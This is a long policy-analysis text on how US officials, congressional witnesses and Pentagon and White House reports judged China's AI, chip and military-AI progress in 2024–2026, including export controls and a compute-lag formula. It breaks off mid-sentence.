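One could infer from the Commerce statements that China's models trail because its chips are years behind, which limits its computing power. Raimondo never set out this argument in full, and on NPR she simply asserted that the US led in models. But without a similar argument, there is little reason to treat a remark about a phone chip as evidence about AI.

A training run's total compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developers manage to use, times the length of the run. If domestic chips are bad, each one is slower, and if yields are low, there are fewer of them. That limits Chinese developers only if they have to use Chinese chips, and in 2024 they did not have to rely on them entirely.

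They could use foreign chips bought before the rules changed and keep buying chips designed to comply with the new rules. Raimondo complained at the Reagan forum that Nvidia had developed a product just below her department's limit. Some also had access to smuggled chips. *Holding back China's chipmaking progress is a fool's errand*, Tom's Hardware's report on her December interview, noted that many Chinese companies could still get banned chips on the black market, but it did not estimate how many chips. That number matters because a few thousand smuggled chips can supply a good research group, while the largest training runs, by Raimondo's account, took tens of thousands.

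Chinese companies can also get around export controls without smuggling, by renting time on restricted processors in data centres in other countries. A rule that stops a processor from entering China does not by itself prevent this. The developer's compute then depends on cloud contracts and hardly at all on the state of SMIC's factories.

If a developer has none of these options and must use domestic chips a third as fast as the best, it can use 30,000 of them where a rival uses 10,000. It will pay more for electricity, and the chips will lose more time passing data to one another, though a government that cares enough can cover the extra cost. But the developer can't buy 30,000 chips from a factory that produces only 5,000 good ones. Estevez's remark about yield therefore bears on AI more directly than Raimondo's remark that Chinese chips are years behind.

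Compute is also an imperfect guide to model capability, because the amount needed for a given level of performance is not fixed. Researchers find ways to train with less compute, and a company that comes second can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be dead ends. But American companies can also adopt a more efficient method once they learn of it, and use the compute they save to train a still larger model. Efficiency therefore helps a follower catch up with last year's best model much more reliably than with this year's.

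Even where every step holds, the years don't carry over from one end to the other. Suppose the follower always has 1/*r* of the leader's training compute, and both multiply their compute by *g* each year. If models depend on compute alone, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years. With compute quadrupling every year (an assumed rate, chosen for illustration), a tenfold shortage gives a lag of about 20 months and a threefold shortage one of less than ten months. If the follower also finds a training method twice as efficient and keeps it secret, the tenfold shortage works like a fivefold one and the lag drops to about 14 months. The age of the follower's chip technology doesn't appear in the formula at all. It matters only through its effect on *r*, and imports, rented compute and sheer quantity can all change that.

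The chain of reasoning supports the weaker conclusion that a country short of compute will find it expensive to keep up and even harder to pull ahead, particularly if the leader keeps building bigger clusters. That is a decent argument for export controls, but it doesn't measure the gap in 2024.

### Did "fool's errand" reverse April's verdict?

In her last weeks in office, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls". Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, summarised her as saying that efforts to restrict China's access to technology had not held back its progress.

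Many readers took this as a change of mind. Asia Times wrote that she "now says" the controls are merely speed bumps, and *US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025), a Dutch trade-press article, said she had called them "largely ineffective". Eight months earlier she had said on television that the controls were working.

Raimondo's quoted words are milder than the summaries. "Hasn't held back the country's progress" is the reporters' phrase. She is quoted calling the controls "speed bumps", which suggests that they do slow China down. Nenni's *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, a repost of the full article on a chip-industry forum, also reports her view that efforts to keep sensitive technology from Beijing "remain important". She repeated her April verdict on Huawei almost unchanged: "It's not a very good phone."

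In April Raimondo said that export controls slow China down, and in December she stressed that they can't stop it and that America will stay ahead only by inventing faster. These views are compatible, and she had put innovation ahead of controls before. The day before the Reagan forum, she told NPR that the CHIPS Act was "the most important thing we can do" to run faster than China, and described the controls as defence and the subsidies as offence (KBIA, *Sec. Gina Raimando on the role of commerce in supporting national security*, 2023). At the forum she warned that controls which go too far deprive American companies of the revenue they need to innovate.

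Her department's conduct in December 2024 also fits the milder reading. On 2 December, three weeks before the interview appeared, it issued new rules on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI processors, and placed some of Huawei's chip facilities on its trade blacklist. Officials who thought the whole effort futile would probably not have taken these steps, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) welcomed in a letter to Raimondo. After leaving office, Raimondo still said in McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness* that it would be foolish to let China have cutting-edge technology that it could use for military purposes. But she wanted controls to be "precision strikes" on the most sophisticated chips and the equipment to make them.

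Some tension remains, though. In December 2023 she had said there was "no way" America would let China catch up, and that it would therefore deny China its best technology. Denying China that technology is an attempt to hold it back. My best guess is that she kept her policy and lowered her expectations of it, but the record can't rule out that she only changed her emphasis for a different audience.

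Republicans in Congress had already attacked the "run faster" idea. A January 2024 report on the bureau by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that relying only on faster innovation "will fail on its own against China", because China subsidises its industries so heavily and steals or extracts so much technology. The committee and Raimondo both wanted to invest in innovation and to deny China technology, but they differed over how much weight to give each. An estimate of how many months the controls had delayed China would help settle the disagreement, but neither gave one.

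### A department judging its own policy

When Raimondo said that the export controls were working, she was judging her own department, and she had strong reasons to judge it favorably. Huawei had embarrassed her in person, and committee chairs had been pressing the bureau about SMIC and Huawei since the month after the phone appeared (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). After Estevez testified in March 2024, the committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (2024) said that witnesses had confirmed a "dire" need to reform the controls. By November, its *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) was alleging "inadequate enforcement" and describing a "shadow network" of companies around Huawei. Commerce clearly liked Raimondo's answer on *60 Minutes*, because its press office sent out the whole piece the same day (Commerce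 Department, *60 Minutes*, 2024).

A common argument is that a department asking for money has every reason to make the threat look bigger. Raimondo did ask for more money. At the Reagan forum she said the bureau had the same budget as a decade earlier, and that its $200 million was "the cost of a few fighter jets". At CSIS she raised the prospect of a second CHIPS Act and joked about doubling the money. By that reasoning, her statement that China was years behind went almost against her department's interest.

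I don't think the two incentives cancel out. Commerce could better defend the controls if China was far behind, and better justify a bigger budget if China might catch up and the consequences would be terrible. "We're a couple of years ahead, and we can't let them catch up" serves both purposes. The statement could still be true, but Commerce would have had reason to make it across a wide range of actual gaps, so it is weak evidence of the gap's real size.

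The concessions deserve more trust because the officials gained nothing by making them. Estevez agreed that a Chinese company may have broken his bureau's rules and ended up with a working chip, and Raimondo admitted that "we" meant Taiwan. The department also had some outside support. Harrell (2024), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said that the controls imposed since October 2022 had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". However, he was judging the strategy, and a policy can be well designed even if the gap between US and Chinese models is small.

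The department's responsibilities also help explain why its officials talked so much about chips. Commerce licenses exports of chips and chipmaking tools, and it distributes the subsidies for factories. Congress asked Raimondo about these matters, and she could act on them. Commerce was also setting up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, which might have been well suited to comparing American and Chinese models, but she told NPR that its work was testing sophisticated models before release and setting standards. She was therefore best placed to compare the two countries' chips, which was the comparison least relevant to chatbots.

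### Kessler puts a number on output

Outside witnesses kept arguing for chip controls after the change of administration. A technology policy researcher told a House panel in April 2025 that the government had "really good authorities" but needed to use them better to close loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee that November, McGuire (2025) called controls on chips and chipmaking equipment critical to keeping the American lead in AI.

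In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez under President Trump, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI processors that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. He warned the members against a false sense of security, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

The 200,000 figure is much more useful than "years behind" because it concerns AI processors rather than a phone chip, and because later evidence can show a number to be wrong. Estimating China's compute would also require the speed of each chip and the number of foreign chips in use. The figure is not obviously small, either. Raimondo had said that training one large language model takes tens of thousands of leading-edge chips. Even with slower processors, a year's output on that scale could supply several serious training runs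 if Chinese companies did not need most of it to serve their customers.

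## What witnesses told Congress, and what Congress's China commission concluded

The witnesses who discussed Chinese AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2024 were mostly calmer than the commissioners questioning them. They described high ambitions, heavy state spending and serious obstacles, and none estimated in their opening remarks how many months or years China was behind. In November, the Commission's top recommendation to Congress was nevertheless a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work.

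### How a hearing produces evidence

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held its first hearing of 2024, on emerging technologies, on 1 February. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), is more than 260 pages long and includes the witnesses' written statements. The Commission describes its mandate as monitoring the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China, so it starts out looking for threats. It called one panel "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", which assumed a race, although the witnesses had come partly to discuss how fast the PLA was moving.

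Each witness submitted a statement, spoke for up to seven minutes and took questions. Nobody had to reconcile the witnesses' statements with each other. Both witnesses on military AI had worked on the Commission's staff, and both wrote that their opinions were their own.

Questions can also lead witnesses to say more than they know. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, asked about an effort by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to build a rival to OpenAI. One witness said he had no specific information. The other, Jacob Stokes, said that every big technology company was building large language models and that ByteDance was probably using TikTok data if it could get it. Helberg then asked them to confirm, "just for the record", that there was a risk of this. Stokes said yes, but quoting only that answer would make a reasonable guess look like a finding.

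### What witnesses knew about the PLA

The first panel dealt with Chinese hardware and software in the United States, and its discussion of data collection continued in the second panel. There, Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed the PLA's use of AI. He had worked on national security for then-Vice President Joe Biden.

Stokes said China was doing extensive research and experiments on military AI, but that public information about the PLA "actually fielding military AI systems at scale remains fairly sparse". China's leaders want the PLA to complete its modernisation by 2035 and become "world-class" by mid-century. They describe three stages: modern equipment, networks that link it, and finally "intelligentization", which adds AI and other new technologies. In 2020 they set a goal to speed up all three together by 2027.

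According to Stokes, PLA planners would rather attack the links between American forces, such as satellites, communications and supply systems, than destroy the forces one ship or tank at a time. The PLA wants AI partly because finding those weak points during a battle means processing more information than people can handle quickly enough.

Stokes cited a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, as evidence of what the PLA was buying. CSET's researchers examined 343 equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI investment, including autonomous vehicles, maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. Contracts are better evidence than speeches because the PLA has committed money, but these predate ChatGPT and don't show whether the systems worked or reached the troops.

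China exports more military drones than any other country, but this too can be a misleading sign of AI capability, because a drone may still depend on a remote pilot. Stokes wrote that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". He was more impressed by China's commercial drone companies, which he thought were world-class at flying swarms, a skill the PLA could adopt quickly.

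He thought the PLA probably already used AI for some cyber operations and for sorting surveillance data. Logistics, maintenance and training would likely come next, because companies already sell similar systems for civilian use. Command decisions would come later, starting with simple tactical ones.

He also listed reasons why the PLA might fall short. It had modernised partly by copying or stealing foreign designs, but now it would have to invent both the technology and the ways to use it. Ageing ships and aircraft would take up more of its budget. One service, the Strategic Support Force, seemed to control most of the AI resources and might not want to share them. Political control could discourage or encourage the use of AI, and Stokes did not claim to know which effect would be stronger. An officer with a political commissar beside him may refuse to rely on a system that sometimes fails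 unpredictably, while leaders who distrust their officers may prefer to rely on AI.

The main weakness of this evidence is secrecy, which Stokes acknowledged. Much of military AI is software, which satellites can't photograph. The public record would be about as sparse whether the PLA had fielded little military AI or hidden a lot of it.

For that reason he recommended a "net assessment", a side-by-side comparison of the two countries' military AI. When Vice Chair Reva Price asked what Congress should do about it, he suggested requiring a new section in the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. He told her that knowing where China stood relative to the United States "in a robust way would be really helpful". He evidently did not think the public had such a comparison in February 2024.

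### Influence operations

Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, of the research organisation RAND, was worried about Chinese influence operations. He had studied PLA researchers' writings on generative AI and found three main proposals: running large networks of fake accounts, releasing deliberately biased models to the public, and weakening support for an enemy's leaders. He had "no direct evidence" that the PLA was using generative AI in its influence operations, but argued that it certainly could.

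His best example was Li Bicheng, a researcher affiliated with the PLA who had worked since at least 2016 on a system for swaying opinion online. By 2019 Li was imagining a fully automated version, which generative AI has since made practical. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also described a 2021 article in which PLA researchers trained a model on the Twitter posts of American officials whose views on China they already knew. They used it to predict the views of other politicians and checked the results with intelligence analysts. He thought the researchers might want such predictions to help choose whom to support or oppose in elections.

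He reasoned that capability plus intent equals a threat, and that China had both. The argument applies well to propaganda because, as he noted, generative AI is open and cheap enough for almost any hostile group to adopt. For the same reason, the argument has little bearing on the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

His account also fits the intelligence agencies' statement a few weeks later that China was "experimenting" with generative AI. He said other Chinese party and government bodies had probably begun to use it, though he could not show that the PLA had.

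Michael Wessel, Helberg's co-chair, took a harder line than either witness. He said theoretical risks had repeatedly become real ones during his years on the Commission. "So if we can think of it, they have thought of it," he said, adding that the Chinese were probably putting it into practice. That assumption is sensible for planning a defence but poor for estimating what China has, because it ignores the difference between planning a system and fielding one, which was central to most of Stokes's evidence.

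The panel's third witness, RAND physicist Edward Parker, gave a clearer ranking of the United States and China in quantum technology than the witnesses on AI gave in their field. He said the United States was at the forefront of almost all the most important parts of quantum technology, but that China appeared to lead in quantum communications. He guessed that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had given up its quantum computing hardware because it was far behind American companies and not catching up.

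### Luong on money, laboratories and talent

Ngor Luong, a senior research analyst at CSET, testified on commercial AI in the third panel. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) includes more numbers than any other AI witness gave that day, though most of them cover much more than AI.

| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $421 billion | 2022 | All Chinese research and development |
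| $23.8 billion | 2023 | Basic research programmes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| $6 billion | 2023 | Basic research programmes of the National Natural Science Foundation |
| $925 million | 2019 | State Key Labs, which do strategic research in many fields |
| $1.4 billion | 2021–2025 | Grants and subsidies for some "Little Giants" |
| $224 billion | Since 2018 | Venture capital for "Little Giants" |

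"Little Giants" are small and medium-sized companies that the Chinese government favours because they work in strategic industries, including manufacturing, hardware and software. There were 12,756 of them in July 2023. The $224 billion is venture capital for all of these companies, not just those working on AI. Wessel asked how much of it came from abroad, and Luong later replied that her source had no ready breakdown even for American investors.

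Luong also described how the state directs money through "government guidance funds". Officials set a target size for each fund and put in 20 to 30 percent to attract private investors who would otherwise find the sector too risky, but the "private" investors are often state-owned companies and state-run banks. Many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Luong told the commissioners that the funds suffered from corruption and waste and that much of the money never reached productive projects. Fundraising fell 35 percent in 2022, partly because local governments were short of cash.

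Announced Chinese AI funding therefore buys less AI than it appears to, though how much less is unclear. Luong did not give a comparable American total or try to estimate how much capability the spending produced. She said China's leaders had chosen to tolerate the waste.

Companies, including Huawei and the voice-recognition firm iFlytek, ran nearly 40 percent of the 469 known State Key Labs in July 2022. The state also owns shares in AI companies. Luong gave the example of Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which a subsidiary of a state-owned group holds 36 percent. She also wrote that a $2.9 million investment from a fund in the city of Hefei accounted for nearly 8 percent of iFlytek's shares in 2021, but this looks wrong because it would value one of China's best-known AI companies at about $36 million.

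Luong wrote that China was clearly a leader in AI research by number of publications, citations and participation in top AI conferences, and that it produced the most AI patents. But she called it "difficult to compare the innovativeness" of Chinese private AI companies with that of American ones. Publications show how many capable researchers a country has, and perhaps where it is heading, but they are weak evidence of how good its best language model is, since a company can build a leading model and publish very little.

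She named several constraints:

- China had enough AI workers to meet only about 10 percent of demand, by one estimate, and graduates in some provinces still struggled to find AI jobs nearby.
- Companies feared the cost of complying with new AI rules. One draft standard would bar a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it was "illegal and unhealthy information".
- Chinese developers of language models seemed to use chips from the American company Nvidia more often than Chinese ones, so export controls would probably hold them back, at least in the short term.
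- Slower economic growth left less money for risky investments.

The talent figure is the least convincing, because estimates of worker "demand" usually depend heavily on what employers say they want. The point about chips is stronger and fits what Commerce officials were saying about China's factories. Luong limited that point to the short term and expected the controls to push Beijing harder towards making its own chips.

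Commissioner Randall Schriver asked whether restricting American investment in Chinese AI would matter much. Luong answered that American investment was "really small" compared with Chinese investment, and that American investors contributed more through their expertise and contacts. She also cautioned that the PLA has to adapt commercial AI systems using military data, which takes time. Helberg had spoken earlier as if language models were ready for military use as soon as a company had built them.

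Like Stokes, who testified the same day, Luong told Congress that it lacked the comparison it most needed, and she asked the government to measure China's capabilities. The first of her three recommendations was that policymakers get "accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power". She also mentioned a proposal for an open-source intelligence centre outside the intelligence community.

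### "Parity means the West is losing"

Helberg made the most alarmed argument at the hearing in his opening statement, before any witness spoke. China has four times America's population, and he said that if it matched American technology and productivity, it could have four times America's economy and maybe four times its military. "So parity means the West is losing," he concluded, and he said the aim should be technological dominance.

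This explains why an alarmed official might not care much about the size of the gap. If a tie counts as defeat, a two-year lead means only that defeat may be two years away. The arithmetic itself is correct, since the size of an economy is its population times its output per person.

But output per person depends on how widely workers adopt technology in their everyday work. The best Chinese model could equal the best American one without changing how most Chinese factories, hospitals and offices work. Helberg's own example supports this. He compared Israel with Nigeria, which has more than 21 times as many people but a smaller economy, and said the reason was technology. Israel did not invent most of the technology it uses, though, and Nigerian companies can buy much of the same equipment, so the difference comes largely from how widely and how well each country uses it.

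### The argument from adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had developed this point into a general argument for worrying less. In September 2023 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China lagged far behind the United States in adopting new technology across its economy, a weakness he calls a "diffusion deficit". Stokes cited an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe when he compared AI to electricity.

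Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can improve almost every industry. Such technologies add to national power slowly, as companies reorganise their work around them and train people to use them. The country that makes the first breakthrough may therefore not be the one that gains most over several decades. People who judge China by its top laboratories, patents and papers will overrate it if its ordinary companies are slow to use what the laboratories produce.

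A rough formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI raises productivity by

$$G = q \times s$$

where *q* is the average gain on tasks for which people use it and *s* is the share of all work on which they use it. In an invented case, American models give a 30 percent gain on 20 percent of work, so productivity rises by 6 percent. Chinese models give a 24 percent gain on 5 percent of work, and productivity rises by 1.2 percent. If China's models catch up completely but its adoption stays the same, the figure reaches only 1.5 percent. If its models stay behind but adoption doubles, it reaches 2.4 percent.

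Luong's testimony partly supports this argument. She quoted Xi Jinping admitting in 2021 that China's ability to turn scientific achievements into practical applications "is weak". She also cited CSET research on how Chinese universities and laboratories struggled to connect basic research with commercial products. Xi had a political motive, since he was urging officials to do better, but he also wanted China to look strong, so he had little to gain by inventing a weakness.

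The argument is weaker as a forecast. Slow adoption of older technologies may be a poor guide to AI, because a company can start using a language model online in an afternoon, while a factory needs years to replace its machines. China could also improve quickly in the industries its government cares about most while the national average stayed low. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment noted that China was pushing adoption hard.

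Ding's argument is strongest on long-run economic power. It is much less reassuring about near-term dangers such as cyberattacks, because an army needs only a few good systems for finding targets or breaking into networks, and it can have them even if most of the country's businesses have not adopted AI.

Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, is another prominent sceptic about Chinese AI. In June 2023 she, Jenny Xiao and Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in Foreign Affairs, which argued that regulating AI would not make America lose its lead. Luong cited the article to support her own point about Nvidia chips. Toner testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024, when a common objection to new AI laws was that they could weaken America in a contest with China.

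### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The Commission's annual report of November 2024 recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI projects a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

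The recommendation gives no estimate of how far China is behind or when either country might reach AGI. When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Commission's February witnesses had not gone that far. None of the recommendations that Stokes, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Luong read out included a crash programme for AGI. Stokes wanted the United States to stay at the cutting edge of military AI, but he wrote that any AI revolution in warfare was "still in its infancy, if it happens at all".

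The missing number matters less under Helberg's view of parity, because any lead then justifies trying to extend it. It still matters to whether "race" is the right word. A government that wants to spend heavily on beating a rival to a particular technology should have some evidence that the rival is pursuing it. Chinese plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 don't show this, because they could refer to robots, cameras, drug discovery or factory software as easily as to AGI.

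The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission had not shown that the Chinese government was in a race to AGI at all. The history of the Manhattan Project makes this objection more serious. Many of the project's scientists feared that Germany was ahead of them, which was reasonable given what they knew, but in late 1944 Allied investigators found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

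Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected on different grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accepted that advanced AI could be decisive for national security, but argued that China would respond if America openly built a technology meant to give itself permanent dominance, perhaps by sabotaging the project or escalating the conflict. On this view, the programme could be a mistake even if China were close behind, and perhaps especially then, because a close rival has more means to interfere.

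The two sides disagree about what kind of technology AI is. If it resembles electricity, as Ding thinks, reaching a milestone a year early matters little compared with how the technology is used over the following decades, and money for training workers may do more good than a secret laboratory. If AGI could do AI research, a lead of a few months might grow so quickly that the follower never caught up, and the Commission's urgency would make more sense. Measurements of the gap in 2024 could not settle this, because nobody had built AGI and observed its effects.

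### From no number to "several months or more"

The discussion changed after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to one of OpenAI's best on several tests. At a February hearing titled "Made in China 2025—Who Is Winning?", the Commission asked directly for the kind of comparison that witnesses had mostly avoided a year earlier. In May, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said that China was doing better than Americans thought.

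Kuiken was comparing China with its reputation in America, and China could exceed that reputation and still be well behind the United States. His remark is better evidence of a change of mood in Washington than of where the two countries stood. It suggests that at least one commissioner thought the earlier, more relaxed view had been wrong.

Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, was much more specific in April 2026, when he said the top Chinese models lagged American ones by "several months or more". The February 2024 witnesses had not estimated this lag in their opening remarks. Chan's "or more" sets no upper limit, so his estimate is also consistent with a lag of a year. A government that expects AGI soon might consider several months a long time, although it is short for a company planning its next product.

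Chan's estimate can't show how much China had gained since February 2024, because Stokes and Luong left no earlier figure to subtract it from.

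## What the Pentagon and the White House said

The White House and the Pentagon made major statements on Chinese AI in the last three months of 2024. Neither gave a figure for the American lead in its main passages on the subject. On 24 October, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States was ahead but might not stay ahead. In December, the Department of Defense described what the PLA hoped to do with AI but reported much less about the AI that Chinese troops already used. A year later, the department wrote that Chinese language models had gained on American ones during 2024.

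### "Intelligentized" warfare

Congress first required a yearly Pentagon report on China's military in the defence law for fiscal year 2000. Lawmakers wanted classified and unclassified versions with an outlook of up to 20 years, so the department has more reason to look ahead than the intelligence agencies do. The department announced the public version on 18 December 2024, on a page titled *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). The Department of Defense's report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2024), covers developments only through early 2024, so its information on AI was many months old when the report was announced.

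The Pentagon's main term for military AI in China is "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's name for the wars it expects to fight, in which armies use AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies at every level.

Intelligentization is the last of the three stages of modernisation that Jacob Stokes described to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February. After watching American forces in the Gulf War, China's leaders told the PLA in 1993 to prepare for local wars under "high-tech conditions". In 2004 they changed this to "informationized" conditions, the networked stage that comes before AI. In an informationized force, a satellite picture of a ship can reach a missile crew within minutes, but people may still have to find the ship in the picture and decide which missile to fire. In an intelligentized force, software would find the ship and recommend the missile,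 and might also guide it.

In 2021 the PLA began to discuss a new "core operational concept", Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. It follows the approach Stokes had described. The PLA would use AI to help find weak points in American forces, which several Chinese services would then strike together. The Pentagon expected the PLA to keep testing and revising such ideas in simulations, war games and exercises, so the concept was still under development in 2024.

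### Plans and fielded systems

The department chose its verbs with some care, and they show how far along each project was.

| Chinese project | The department's wording | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Command platform for sharing information between units | "is fielding" | Entering service |
| Software that combines many kinds of data for commanders | "has already begun" | In some use |
| Commercial AI and robots | "procured" | Bought |
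| Autonomous vehicles, maintenance, target recognition | "is invested in" | Money committed |
| AI to improve missile sensors | "plans to use" | Planned |
| "Algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030 | "expects to field" | The PLA's own forecast |
| AI to support command decisions | "aspirations" | Hoped for |
| Generative AI for war games | A PLA professor "recommended" it | Proposed |

Only the top two rows describe things Chinese units were clearly using, and neither is good evidence of advanced AI. The command platform lets units communicate and share intelligence, which is mostly informatization. The data software may use AI, but the department wrote of "big data analytics", which can mean ordinary statistics. Buying a commercial robot shows interest, and perhaps a trial, but doesn't show whether the robot reached a combat unit.

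The 2030 row is the department's report of what the PLA expects to have by then, not an American forecast. For nuclear weapons, the department gave its own estimates of more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024 and over 1,000 by 2030. It could also count 320 missile silos in three new fields. It had no similar count of military AI systems, so the published account of AI depends much more on what Chinese officers write and Chinese leaders announce.

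Those sources are useful for learning what the PLA wants, but they are poor evidence of what it will achieve. For example, the Pentagon wrote that China had probably still not reached the most important goals of "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan it announced in 2015. In the same report, the Pentagon wrote that China aimed to overtake the West in AI research and development by 2025 and to lead the world in AI by 2030. The report came out two weeks before 2025 began, but the Pentagon did not comment there on whether China was on course to meet the 2025 goal.

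The Pentagon's report said China's shrinking access to Western technology "may impede" the PLA's progress towards a fully intelligentized force, although China was trying to make the critical parts at home. At least 15 senior officers and defence executives lost their posts in a corruption purge between July and December 2023, which the report said may have disrupted the PLA's modernisation goals for 2027. One of them, Defence Minister Li Shangfu, had run the department that buys the PLA's weapons from 2017 to 2022.

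China also abolished the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, two months after Stokes told the Commission that the force seemed to control most of the PLA's AI resources and might not want to share them. The Pentagon said China's leaders had placed the force's space and cyber branches directly under the top military commission and created a new branch to run networks. This could resolve Stokes's concern, or it could leave three organisations unwilling to share their resources.

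PLA media also complain about the "Five Incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Software that recommends decisions would appeal to an army with that problem, but officers who can't judge a battle themselves would also have trouble noticing when the software is wrong.

### Where the Pentagon placed China

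The department readily ranked China in some fields. It said China had the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and the largest navy by number of ships. It ranked China second to the United States in operational satellites. It also said the PLA lacked recent combat experience and had serious weaknesses in long-distance logistics and urban warfare.

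It called Chinese researchers "world leaders in certain AI applications", such as facial recognition and natural language processing. Natural language processing went beyond the intelligence agencies' list of China's strengths that year, which did not cover language in general.

Natural language processing is the field of getting computers to handle human language, including translation, search and large language models. Taken literally, the Pentagon's statement placed Chinese researchers among the leaders in the technology behind ChatGPT. But the department cited no test or ranking, and the phrase would also fit a country that excels at machine translation or at systems that work in Chinese. The statement therefore doesn't establish that Chinese language models matched American ones in early 2024, and the department's later wording counts against that reading.

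The Pentagon was more cautious about chips. It said Chinese companies were marketing AI chips of their own design, but that China still relied on foreign tools and software to make such hardware. Commerce officials had stressed China's weakness in manufacturing in the spring, and Raimondo had called a phone chip "years behind", but the Pentagon did not say how far behind China was.

The department discussed large language models mainly as a tool for propaganda. According to a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA had too few people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content. Generative AI was a possible way around this shortage. Avril Haines had made a similar point in March about foreign propagandists in general. The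 department named Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei among the many Chinese organisations developing generative AI, but in that passage it did not say how good their models were.

Commercial companies are relevant to a report on China's military because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The department wrote that Beijing knows the PLA can't reach the level of AI it wants without help from companies and universities. The PLA has therefore held AI competitions, set up joint research centres and used public purchasing platforms to find civilian suppliers. Funds linked to the policy total tens of billions of dollars, but they cover every kind of technology. The department said that China spreads such investment so widely that it is hard to add up.

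The military importance of a commercial gap depends on how well military-civil fusion works. If the PLA can adopt a company's model within weeks, the lag between the best Chinese and American models is nearly a military lag as well. Adoption could take years if officers distrust outsiders or the model has to be adapted with military data, as Luong had cautioned. The department described at length how the policy works, but in its main passages on AI it gave no example of a PLA unit adopting a Chinese company's language model.

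### Sullivan on a lead that is "not guaranteed"

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, dated 24 October 2024, tells the defence and intelligence agencies how to use AI and protect the American lead in it. Biden had ordered it a year earlier in his executive order on AI, and at nearly 40 pages it was the fullest statement of its kind so far, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), officials said its purpose was to "maintain our edge over rivals" while building safeguards, which implies that the United States was already ahead.

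CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the memorandum concentrates on frontier models and the computing power behind them. Hanna Dohmen, one of the researchers who contributed to the piece, thought the memorandum was partly motivated by a wish to keep rivals such as China from profiting from AI. SpaceDaily reported that the memorandum also has a classified annex, which deals mainly with threats from adversaries. If the White House had an estimate of Chinese capability, the annex would be a natural place for it.

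National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave the fullest public explanation in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that American companies "lead the world in frontier AI" and had given the country "a real national security lead". He added that America was "continuing to build a meaningful AI advantage". He supported these claims with a list of what the administration had done about talent, chips and safety standards. Those actions might explain why America was ahead, but they don't show by how much.

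Sullivan called the rest "the bad news" and said, "Our lead is not guaranteed." He warned that America could squander its lead if it did not use AI more quickly, and could fall behind if it did not build enough power stations for its data centres, which he thought might need tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power. He did not predict that America would lose its lead, say that the gap was closing, or give a date by which China might catch up.

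Electricity was a fairly new theme. Commerce officials had talked about whether China could get enough chips, while Sullivan was pointing to a possible shortage in America. He also complained that federal money for non-defence research had fallen that year while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year. He left out the size of the two budgets, and a smaller budget can grow quickly for several years and still be smaller.

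His greatest worry was adoption. He told the officers that the country could have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". The reasoning can be put in a simple formula. Let *L* be the time lag between the best American and Chinese models, and let *d* be the delay in each country between finishing a model and getting it to the troops. The lead that matters in a war is then

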